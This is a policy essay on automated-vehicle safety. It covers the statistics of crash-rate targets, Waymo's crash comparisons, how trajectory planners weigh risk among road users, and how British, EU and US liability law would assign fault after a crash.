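A target of 10⁻⁹ is easy to state but almost impossible to check by driving. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to drive for so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

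e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For 10⁻⁹ this is three billion hours, which would take the fleet of 3,000 robotaxis more than 270 years. The European figure requires 30 million hours, or less than three years for the same fleet. European manufacturers would generally need longer, because the small-series scheme limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. (The Commission has begun to lift the limit, starting with valet parking.)

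These totals assume that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion. A system that only just met the target would have a 95% chance of at least one death in the original three billion hours, and so of failing the test. Even a system ten times safer than the target would fail about a quarter of the time. A major software update also makes it doubtful whether the earlier hours still count.

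Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped to avoid most of this driving by testing independent sensing systems separately. If two systems each make a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and the errors are unrelated, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then check each system with roughly 95,000 hours of error-free driving.

The saving in test driving depends on the two systems' errors being unrelated. If 1% of one system's errors coincide with the other's, perhaps because fog affects both, the combined rate is about 300 times the target. Testing each system separately would not reveal this overlap. Engineers would have to find the shared weakness by other means or go back to driving an impractical number of hours.

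### Why Britain declined a numerical target

In Britain, a respondent to the government's call for evidence and a participant in its workshops both suggested a number. Automated vehicles could, for example, have to crash a certain percentage less often than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport rejected the idea in June 2026 because:

- showing that a vehicle met the number would take a large volume of evidence, and British deployments will be too small to provide it in the short to medium term;
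- risk differs between types of road, and local data are often too thin for a fair comparison;
- official statistics miss some collisions, and several police forces have had problems recording them;
- crash figures arrive after the vehicles are on the road, too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise them.

These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorisation, but they are less persuasive against setting a target for later. The Act already requires the minister to report every year on whether automated vehicles are achieving its safety goals. A number chosen in advance would make it harder to describe a disappointing result as satisfactory. The government set such a target for roads as a whole in January 2026, aiming to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035.

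### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has published by far the most detailed comparison. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

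The company's safety data page gives more detail for the 220.6 million miles to March 2026. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 863 | 156 | −82% |
| With pedestrians | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | −84% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 340 | 13 | −96% |
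| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |

Human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and Waymo had three. Even allowing for the random variation in so small a number, Waymo's underlying rate is very likely at least 80% lower than that of human drivers.

The percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure, assuming that 32% are unreported. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo's injury crash rate is only slightly higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but the human rate is three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. The reported reduction is therefore 62% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

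Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, because nobody has good enough data on when people drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the comparison as limited because the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, even 270 million miles would produce only about three deaths, which is far too few for a precise comparison of deaths.

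The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data show that Waymo is much safer than existing traffic but don't directly compare it with a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because there is no count of the miles they drive. The Department for Transport also treats the results cautiously, as evidence about one operator in the United States.

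Even with these reservations, Waymo's record makes a relative target look much more practical than 10⁻⁹. Injuries, unlike deaths, are common enough to measure within a few years. Waymo had already found large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists after 56.7 million miles, in a paper accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*. But a regulator can only use this kind of evidence once a fleet is on the road, so the people around the first vehicles are exposed to the risk before it has been measured.

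### Lower total risk with different victims

Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 while walking or cycling. Automated vehicles reduce deaths in cars to 40 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 30. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, yet walking and cycling have become much more dangerous.

Waymo's figures don't show risk shifting onto people outside cars, since the reductions for those people are at least as large as the overall reduction. But Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that such a shift can happen even when total deaths fall. They discuss an estimate that introducing automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent 500,000 more deaths over fifty years than waiting. They object that the total doesn't show who is killed, and that the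 people who take on more risk may never have agreed to it. They concede that nobody has explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. With an automated fleet, the public at least has a chance to discuss how risk is shared before someone programs the vehicles.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already put numbers on one such choice. They treat buses and shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers differently, because hard braking can throw those passengers to the floor. For these vehicles, the assumed braking is only 2.4 m/s² if a car cuts in front, but 6 m/s² if a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a shuttle has to avoid the car only if the time to collision is above 3.05 seconds, compared with 1.41 seconds for a vehicle with belted passengers.

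The two braking rates rank the standing passengers' safety above that of the people in the other car, who have seat belts and the car's body to protect them, but below that of a cyclist. This order seems reasonable, and it is unusually easy to examine, because anyone can read the two numbers and ask why a shuttle shouldn't simply require its passengers to sit down.

### Passing a cyclist beside oncoming traffic

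Most sharing of risk happens inside the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. A planner that weighs risk considers many possible paths. For each one it estimates every person's probability of being in a collision (p) and how severe their injuries would be (s). It multiplies these together, applies a weight (w) to each person, and adds up the results:

cost = w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + w₃p₃s₃ + …

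The software then picks the path with the lowest cost, usually after adding terms for delay and comfort.

Suppose an automated car is passing a cyclist while another car comes the other way. The automated car has 2.4 metres to divide between its gap to the cyclist and its gap to the oncoming car. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works:

- With 1.2 metres on each side, the chance of hitting the cyclist is 8 in a million and the chance of hitting the oncoming car is 1 in a million, because bicycles wobble more than cars.
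- Each additional 20 centimetres of room halves the chance of a collision on that side. It also doubles the chance on the other side, which loses the same amount of room.
- A collision with the cyclist has a 50% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and hurts nobody else. A collision with the oncoming car has a 25% chance of seriously injuring the automated car's passenger, and the same chance of injuring the other driver.

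The planner's choice then depends on the weights. The last four columns give serious injuries per million passes:

| Weights | Gap to cyclist | Gap to oncoming car | Cyclist | Passenger | Other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Passenger counts three times | 1.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Cyclist counts twice | 1.6 m | 0.8 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

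Tripling the weight given to the passenger moves the car only 10 centimetres, too little for an observer to notice, but raises the cyclist's risk by about 40%. A company might be tempted to do this because the passenger is its customer. Doubling the weight given to the cyclist exposes all three people to the same risk, but causes slightly more injuries in total than equal weights do. A developer therefore has to decide whether sharing the risk equally is worth about one extra serious injury in six million passes.

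The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone, and then pass with 2.1 metres of clearance. That would reduce the total to about 0.18 serious injuries per million passes. If waiting takes ten seconds, passengers give up about 1,050 hours in total for each serious injury prevented. That is far less than the 125,000 hours that American drivers saved for each extra death when states raised their speed limits. With these numbers, choosing to wait matters much more than carefully planning how to pass between the cyclist and the oncoming car.

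### Planners that count everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) turned this kind of weighing into a working planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. The planner scores each path on five principles: reduce total risk, protect the person who is worst off, treat people equally, give less protection to those responsible for creating the risk, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk. The developer decides how much each principle counts.

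The principles can conflict. In the cyclist example, reducing total risk puts the car 1.5 metres from the cyclist, while protecting the worst-off person puts it at 1.6. If the oncoming driver has drifted over the centre line, the responsibility principle would move the car still further from the cyclist. Critics of the 2023 paper have also said that some of its principles can directly oppose one another and that the paper takes some of them out of context. Weighting the principles settles each conflict, but somebody still has to justify the weights.

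Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners usually estimate risk from the automated car's point of view, although the same encounter can look quite different to someone else. A cyclist who can't see the car behind has little idea what it will do next, and would be hurt far more badly in a collision than the car's occupants. They built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two.

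They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, including turning at junctions, merging and driving on a highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the car minimising its own risk and three times with each of the other two settings, to represent low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do.

Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average risk reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in too much danger. Under the average setting, the car still accelerated into a narrow gap in one merging scenario when others could easily predict its movements, but it slowed down and took a larger gap when they could not.

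This is a useful demonstration that a small increase in one vehicle's risk can reduce the risk to several other road users. But the percentages measure the planner's own estimate of risk, not injuries. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, and the researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand. About 80% of the scenarios came from a single type of T-junction. The exact tradeoff between the car's risk and everyone else's would probably differ on real streets.

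Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving policy instead of calculating each path from fixed weights. They are particularly concerned with pedestrians and cyclists, and cite 7,522 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2022. Their software earns rewards for driving well and incurs a cost for putting people at risk, again based on the probability and severity of a collision. Training seeks the highest reward that keeps the expected total cost below a threshold, η:

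maximise reward, subject to cost ≤ η

A multiplier adjusts automatically during training, increasing the penalty whenever the measured risk is too high. Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic, so the software also replays them more often than routine ones. In recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the software reduced measured risk more than the methods it was compared with, while still driving well.

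The test probably made pedestrians and cyclists too easy to predict. The software used a neural network to predict where cars would go, but for pedestrians and cyclists it used the paths they actually took, with some random error added. A real car doesn't have that information, and pedestrians and cyclists are the people the method most needs to protect.

The method also makes the ethical choice less visible. In the cyclist example, a critic can find the passenger's weight and ask why it is three. With this method, a developer chooses η, and training finds the penalty that keeps risk within that limit. Because η limits the total expected risk over many encounters, a critic can't tell from it how much room the car will leave a particular cyclist.

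### Ranked rules and the solid line

Some researchers think developers shouldn't trade certain duties against each other at all. In 2019 a team at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks", which rank a vehicle's duties by importance. The software first compares possible paths on the most important duty, and uses a lower one only to choose between paths that do equally well on every duty above it, so no amount of convenience can outweigh even a slight breach of a more important duty.

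Suppose the road ahead is now clear, but a solid line forbids the car from moving out far enough to give the cyclist 1.5 metres. The car has three options:

| Option | Leaves the cyclist 1.5 m | Keeps to its side of the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | None |
| Cross the line | Yes | No | None |
| Stay behind the cyclist | Yes | Yes | 75 seconds |

The car's behavior depends on how three priorities are ranked: keeping the cyclist safe, not crossing the line, and avoiding delay. If they are ranked in that order, the car stays behind the cyclist. If the cyclist's safety comes first, then avoiding delay, then the line, the car crosses the line to pass. If the line comes first, then avoiding delay, then the cyclist's safety, the car squeezes past without crossing. Anyone can understand and dispute these rankings without knowing how to estimate the probability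 of a collision.

Strict ranking, though, produces unreasonable behaviour in either order. A car that ranks the line above delay will follow the cyclist for an hour rather than cross the line, even with an empty road ahead, while one that ranks delay above the line will cross to save one second. To get sensible behaviour, a developer would have to add a rule such as "don't delay traffic by more than a minute" and rank it above the line. The one-minute limit is another parameter, and choosing it requires the same weighing of time against legality that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

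The problem is worse if the software ranks people. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. If the cyclist comes first, the planner would presumably accept a large increase in the passenger's risk for a tiny reduction in the cyclist's. Ranking seems better suited to duties that should almost never be overridden, such as not hitting anyone, with weights used for the remaining choices.

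British law already lets a driver cross the solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A car that strictly obeys the law has to wait behind a cyclist doing 12 mph.

In interviews about a similar case with a double yellow line, Suryana and colleagues asked the 18 experts what the car would do, but some also said what it should do. Several thought it should overtake, because holding up traffic frustrates people and can increase risk, or because a cyclist may find a car close behind stressful. Only one expert, the only specialist in automated vehicle law, said explicitly that the car should follow the cyclist.

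Some experts thought following the cyclist was safer because the car wouldn't have to enter the opposite lane, while others thought overtaking was safer because it kept traffic moving. Ranking safety first would therefore not settle the matter until someone had estimated which choice was safer. Several experts also expected the human in the car to take over and pass the cyclist anyway, which isn't possible in a vehicle without a driver.

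Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, suggest involving the people affected before the developer settles the order of priorities. They would start with a simulated car that gives little importance to a cyclist's comfort, and search for situations in which it passes legally but too close. Developers would show cyclists these situations in different light and on different road surfaces, then revise the priorities and repeat. Rakow and colleagues expect this to bring up concerns such as noise and splashing water, which a planner based only on injuries would leave out. It is still a proposal, but it would be a better way to find out what cyclists want than asking 18 experts.

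### Personal characteristics and groups of road users

The risk formula gives each person a separate weight, so a developer could in principle give a child a higher weight than an adult, or a doctor a higher weight than a prisoner. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving bans weighing lives by personal characteristics when a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another. The law also requires vehicles to be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and to put human life above everything else.

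The law follows a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission, which gave age, sex and physical or mental condition as examples of such characteristics. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of people hurt. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

The ban clearly applies to the weight w, but less clearly to the severity s. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die if a car hits them at the same speed. A planner that used this difference would steer towards the younger person, which looks much like weighing lives by age, although the developer might describe it as an accurate forecast of injuries. The safest way to comply is to calculate severity from speed, mass and whether the person is inside a vehicle, and to leave out age. Slowing down because a child is nearby doesn't raise the same problem,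 because it needn't put anyone else's life at risk.

The German rule also covers only a small part of driving, because it applies only once danger to someone's life is unavoidable. The car passing the cyclist could have waited, so a developer who counted harm to the passenger three times would not obviously break the rule, even though the fleet would injure more cyclists.

The sixth of Britain's draft safety principles covers more of this everyday risk. Under it, automated vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The Department for Transport originally proposed a separate principle on equality and fairness, and most respondents supported it.

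The principle's wording may be weaker than the policy behind it. In explaining the draft, the department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the principle rules out only a disproportionate increase in risk, which suggests that a proportionate one would be acceptable. If a fleet halved deaths among car passengers but raised cyclists' risk by 5%, a developer could argue that the fleet complied. The department should either remove the word "disproportionate" or explain how large an increase it would allow.

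A standard would also need a way to detect whether a fleet puts one group of road users at greater risk than human drivers do. In Waymo's data, human drivers would have had about one injury crash with a cyclist every four million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 12 million miles without injuring a cyclist. For a group involved in crashes a hundredth as often, perhaps wheelchair users, it would have to drive more than a billion miles without injuring one of them.

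Regulators could learn how automated cars share risk between road users much sooner from driving records than from crash statistics. The cars record the position of everything they detect, so a company could report how much room its fleet leaves when passing cyclists, wheelchair users and oncoming cars, and how often its cars wait. If a software update made the fleet pass 10 centimetres closer to bicycles, regulators could see the change in those records within days, long before enough cyclists had been hurt to affect the statistics.

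## Who answers for a crash once the parameters are written down

A fleet's driving records can show who bears the risk before anyone is hurt. After a crash, somebody also has to pay. Lawyers on each side will search RSS and R157 for numbers that help their client, but neither document settles a claim for compensation. Courts decide those claims under older rules, which can lead to a different result for the same crash.

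### One cut-in under four tests

An automated car is driving at 108 km/h on a dry motorway, past a 500-metre queue in the next lane. A car in the queue, moving at 36 km/h, pulls out in front of it. Its sideways movement is visible for 0.75 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. At that moment the gap is 36 metres and the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. The automated car takes another 0.35 seconds to respond, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 26 km/h. A rear passenger in the other car is injured.

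| Test | Question | Result for the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, 2017 version | Did it depart from its proper response? | Not responsible |
| R157's cut-in rule | Was the time to collision above 2.02 seconds? | No duty to avoid this crash |
| Negligence | Would a careful driver have slowed earlier or braked harder? | Uncertain |
| Product liability | Was the car less safe than people are entitled to expect? | Uncertain, but the maker may owe the whole loss |

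Under RSS, the driver who pulled out is responsible. With the parameters used earlier for a quick-reacting car, the minimum safe gap at these speeds is about 92 metres. The automated car had to make only a minimal evasive effort, and it braked harder than required. The later version of RSS is stricter because it includes a wider duty to avoid crashes. Had the car braked at 8 m/s², it would have needed only 32 metres, so it could have stopped closing the gap in time unless someone was close behind.

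R157 leads to a similar split. At this closing speed, the cut-in rule applies only when the gap is more than about 40 metres, but a car that had stronger brakes and didn't use them might still breach the regulation's wider duty to avoid collisions. Either way, R157 determines whether a design deserves approval, not who compensates the passenger.

In negligence, the passenger has to prove that a driver owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, note that the duty is rarely disputed, since British courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. The driver who pulled out almost certainly broke it. But that driver may have too little insurance to cover a serious injury, and any insurer who pays will want to know whether somebody else should share the bill.

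The claim against the automated car's maker would probably start with the decision to pass a slow queue at 108 km/h, which came before either RSS or the cut-in rule began to apply. At 90 km/h, the car would have needed only 24 metres to avoid the collision.

### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank, with nobody aboard to call for help. When the case reached a federal appeals court in 1947, as *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on the barge. Hand expressed the question as an inequality:

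B < P × L

Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of the loss (L).

Slowing to 90 km/h alongside the queue delays the automated car by 3.3 seconds. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that delay costs about two cents. If the crash causes $100,000 of harm, slowing is worthwhile when it prevents more than one such crash in 5.4 million passes. If five cars behind, each carrying one person, also have to slow down, the total cost is six times as large and the threshold rises to one crash in 900,000 passes.

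No human driver knows P this precisely. A company with 3,000 cars that each pass ten queues a day makes 11 million passes a year, so it could estimate P from its own records. That makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have known the risk.

Braking harder is even less of a burden, because it matters only in emergencies. It is uncomfortable and may surprise a driver behind, but on an empty road it has almost no downside.

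A published parameter gives a court something to compare the car with, where otherwise the two sides' experts would argue about what a careful driver would have done. The passenger's lawyer can rerun the crash at 8 m/s² instead of 6, show that the cars never touch, and ask how burdensome the change would have been. The company can answer that 6 is the value assumed in R157. British judges seldom write the inequality down, but they weigh much the same factors. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball on the road outside, largely because balls so rarely got that far.

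A written tradeoff can also damage the company that wrote it. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, after hearing that the company knew of inexpensive ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank and hadn't used them. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Developers therefore have a reason not to write down a calculation like the two-cent one, even though their cars will still make the tradeoff.

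### Whether compliance is a defence

The carmaker's best argument is that its car met the standard. In American, British and EU law, that argument usually helps but is seldom enough to win the case.

| Law | Effect of meeting a safety rule | Effect of breaking one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually evidence of care, not a defence | Often negligence in itself |
| Britain | Evidence; a defence to a product claim only if the law required the defect | Evidence, in the case of the Highway Code |
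| European Union | One circumstance among several; a defence only if complying caused the defect | Courts presume a defect, but the maker can rebut this |

Under American federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. Some states give manufacturers more protection. In Texas, for example, a product that met the relevant mandatory federal standard is presumed not to be defective, though the claimant can still prove otherwise.

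A federal standard occasionally blocks a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. No federal standard sets an automated car's following distance or its speed when passing a queue, so a claim about those choices is unlikely to conflict with one.

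Voluntary standards such as IEEE 2846 carry less weight. Judge Learned Hand dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse automatically breaches the duty of care, although some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. In Britain, failing to follow the Highway Code doesn't in itself make a driver liable, but either side may rely on that failure in court. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a project to translate the Code's rules for junctions into logic that software can follow, treats those rules as a partial description of how a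 driver meets the duty of care.

The British and EU defences for legally required defects would protect a maker only if the law had forced it to build the car in a dangerous way. R157 sets a minimum and does not stop a car from braking at 8 m/s² or slowing beside a queue, so the maker in the cut-in crash could not use these defences.

### Britain's insurer-first scheme

Britain has separated paying the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or the maker careless. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that people inside the automated car can claim too, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer pays less if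 the injured person was partly to blame, and it can recover the money from whoever was liable under ordinary law.

The insurer is liable even if the automated vehicle only partly caused the accident. In the cut-in crash, though, the insurer could argue that the other driver was the only cause. A court would then probably have to decide whether the automated car was going too fast or braked too gently, and the passenger would again face something like a negligence case. The scheme works best for crashes where the automated car clearly made the mistake.

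The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal and regulatory responsibility. It distinguishes between the person in the car and the company behind the driving system:

- **The user-in-charge** is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. Under section 47 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity has limits, chiefly where the vehicle has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out.
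- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that a public register will name this company for each authorised vehicle.

A vehicle that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

The Department for Transport's *Regulatory framework for the safe and responsible self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* (2022) explains that road traffic law had held the driver accountable for more than a century, and that automation removes the driver. Some other countries left the person in the car with some duties, such as watching for emergency vehicles. The department thought this exposed users to legal risk and defeated much of the purpose of the technology, since nobody can work or read while keeping watch.

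The company takes on only part of the driver's legal responsibility. If its car breaks a traffic law or stops meeting the self-driving test, regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem or compensate people, or suspend its authorisation. It can also be prosecuted for misleading regulators about safety. According to the Department for Transport, separate inspectors will investigate crashes to find causes without assigning blame, much as air accident inspectors do.

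For a fleet, the regulatory powers may matter more than the compensation, because a compliance notice could change how every car passes a queue, while paying one passenger need not change anything about the driving. The full scheme is not yet in force.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product liability rules directly affect the manufacturer. EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from the original 9 December, which Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still uses. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification, possibly including a software update, may bring one under the new rules.

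Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and a maker that controls its updates can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. A later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, which removes one reason not to improve the software.

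The most important provision for the injured passenger is that, if the automated car was defective, its maker's liability to the passenger isn't reduced because another driver also caused the crash. RSS would assign all the responsibility to the driver who pulled out, while the directive could make the automated car's maker pay the passenger in full. The maker could then seek a contribution from that driver under national law. If that driver was hurt, their own fault could reduce or defeat their claim.

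The directive also makes it harder to keep parameters private. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the car's braking limits and its rules for passing slow traffic. The court must protect trade secrets, but it presumes the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely.

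How much this helps victims will depend on national courts. Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, expects the presumptions to considerably reduce the claimant's burden of proof, and reports that Sweden sees them as reversing that burden in practice. Member states may also choose whether to exempt makers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Finland's draft law leaves that defence out, while Germany and Sweden planned to keep it.

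As of June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its national law, though ten other countries had published drafts. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

### Holding a computer driver to a human duty of care

Even under strict product liability, a claimant must show that the product was defective, which can be expensive. Suppose an automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited the owner to do. The case would be simple if a person had been driving, but a product claim may require experts to find what was wrong with the software.

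*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a new legal category, the "computer driver". A victim could sue the manufacturer for ordinary negligence whenever the computer's driving would have been negligent in a human. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) explains that the benchmark is an attentive and unimpaired person in similar circumstances. The usual rules on shared fault would still apply, so the manufacturer could argue that the driver who pulled out of the queue should bear most of the loss. Victims could still bring a product claim.

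Under this proposal, the car's overall safety record does not affect whether it was negligent in a particular crash. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

One objection is that this is unfair to a safe fleet, because the company pays whenever its car makes a mistake that a careful human would have avoided, but earns nothing for preventing crashes that no human could have prevented. If that discouraged companies from replacing human drivers, more people could die. The objection would be strong for a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers. But a fleet that really has 80% fewer injury crashes should pay much less for its remaining mistakes than human drivers' insurers pay over the same distance.

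A second difficulty is that someone still has to define "attentive". In the cut-in crash, a driver who reacted to the first sideways movement within 0.75 seconds would have started braking just as the tyre reached the 0.3-metre point. Braking at 6 m/s², that driver would have avoided the other car by nearly 3 metres. A driver who began to react only at that point would have hit it, even braking at 8 m/s². A jury would have to decide which of these two drivers counts as attentive, as regulators do when they choose a reference driver, but it would decide after the crash, and another jury might decide differently.

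The human benchmark may also be too lenient on a machine. If the jury chose the slower person as the benchmark, the computer driver would escape liability for its braking. The victim could bring a product claim instead, but would then need the expensive experts again.

The proposal is strongest where human drivers use context. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman would ask how cautious the car was in the Santa Monica crash rather than how quickly it reacted. A lawyer could ask the same question about the motorway queue without examining the software.

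### Designing to the threshold

Mobileye presented RSS from the start as a way to settle fault. When its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, introduced the model in Seoul, the company proposed "setting clear rules for fault in advance", according to Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents*. One of its examples was a reckless cut-in. The company said the formal rules, together with data from the car's sensors, could determine responsibility quickly and conclusively. In a later document, Mobileye described RSS as a way to clarify liability between automated cars and human drivers, and predicted that automated cars would be *responsible* for a thousand times fewer crashes.

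That prediction leaves out crashes in which someone else is to blame. Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi fleet that keeps braking for no visible reason. The drivers behind take the blame each time, but the fleet has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers. In another example, based on a 2022 crash in California, a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding driver, predicted a collision and stopped in that driver's lane. The speeding driver may bear most of the fault, but the robotaxi could have waited. Koopman and Widen want fleets to do better than human drivers both on the crashes the fleets cause and on all crashes.

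A carmaker's financial incentive to design only to R157's threshold depends largely on whether courts treat compliance as a complete defense. Suppose better brakes and software would cost $30 a car and prevent $100 of expected injuries over the car's life, all in cut-ins just below the threshold. If meeting the threshold ended the maker's liability, the maker would save $30 by leaving the improvement out, and other people would bear the $100. Under the Hand formula, that choice is negligent because the improvement costs less than the injuries it would prevent. Under strict liability, the maker pays the $100 and so has a reason to spend the $30.

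Making the automated car's owner or maker pay for everything would create a different problem. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) points out that people may take less care around automated cars. A driver who expects the car behind to brake, and its maker to pay if it doesn't, has less reason to wait for a proper gap. Rules on shared fault, and the maker's right to recover money from a careless driver, still give drivers some reason to be careful.

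Clear thresholds also make it easier to enforce duties that were previously very hard to enforce. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, and interprets it as permission to drive assertively and an obligation not to drive aggressively. Police and courts have always been able to blame a human for following too closely, but they seldom know how large the gap was, whereas an automated car records it. If the maker has adopted a minimum distance and the car was 5 metres closer than that, the maker will struggle to explain why that was reasonable.

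The same is true of R157. If the other car had pulled out 44 metres ahead instead of 36, the maker couldn't have excused the crash by blaming the other driver's recklessness, because the cut-in rule would have required the automated car to avoid it. In an EU court, the breach would also have raised a presumption that the automated car was defective. If courts keep treating the regulation as a minimum, a claimant could still challenge the maker over a cut-in between 32 and 40 metres by asking why the automated car didn't brake fully.

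## Whether codified driving rules amount to value alignment

In September 1899, a car hit Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar near Central Park in New York. The car was unusually close to the streetcar because a truck was parked beside the lane. Bliss died the next day and became the first person killed by a car in the United States. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, but the court acquitted him because the crash was unintentional. He had broken no traffic law, and New York didn't have a traffic code until 1903.

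*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) points out that the acquittal settled the driver's guilt but not how a good driver would have behaved. Passengers get off streetcars, so perhaps the driver should have slowed down before entering the narrow gap. A modern driving rule could likewise help a court assign blame without aligning the car with anyone's values.

### Four tests

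Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers' main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People hold different and reasonable beliefs about what matters, so whoever encoded a single theory would be imposing it on everyone else. In Gabriel's view, the process for choosing principles should give no party an arbitrary advantage, include everyone who is willing to cooperate, produce detailed guidance and leave few gaps. It should also allow for the possibility that a whole society is wrong about something.

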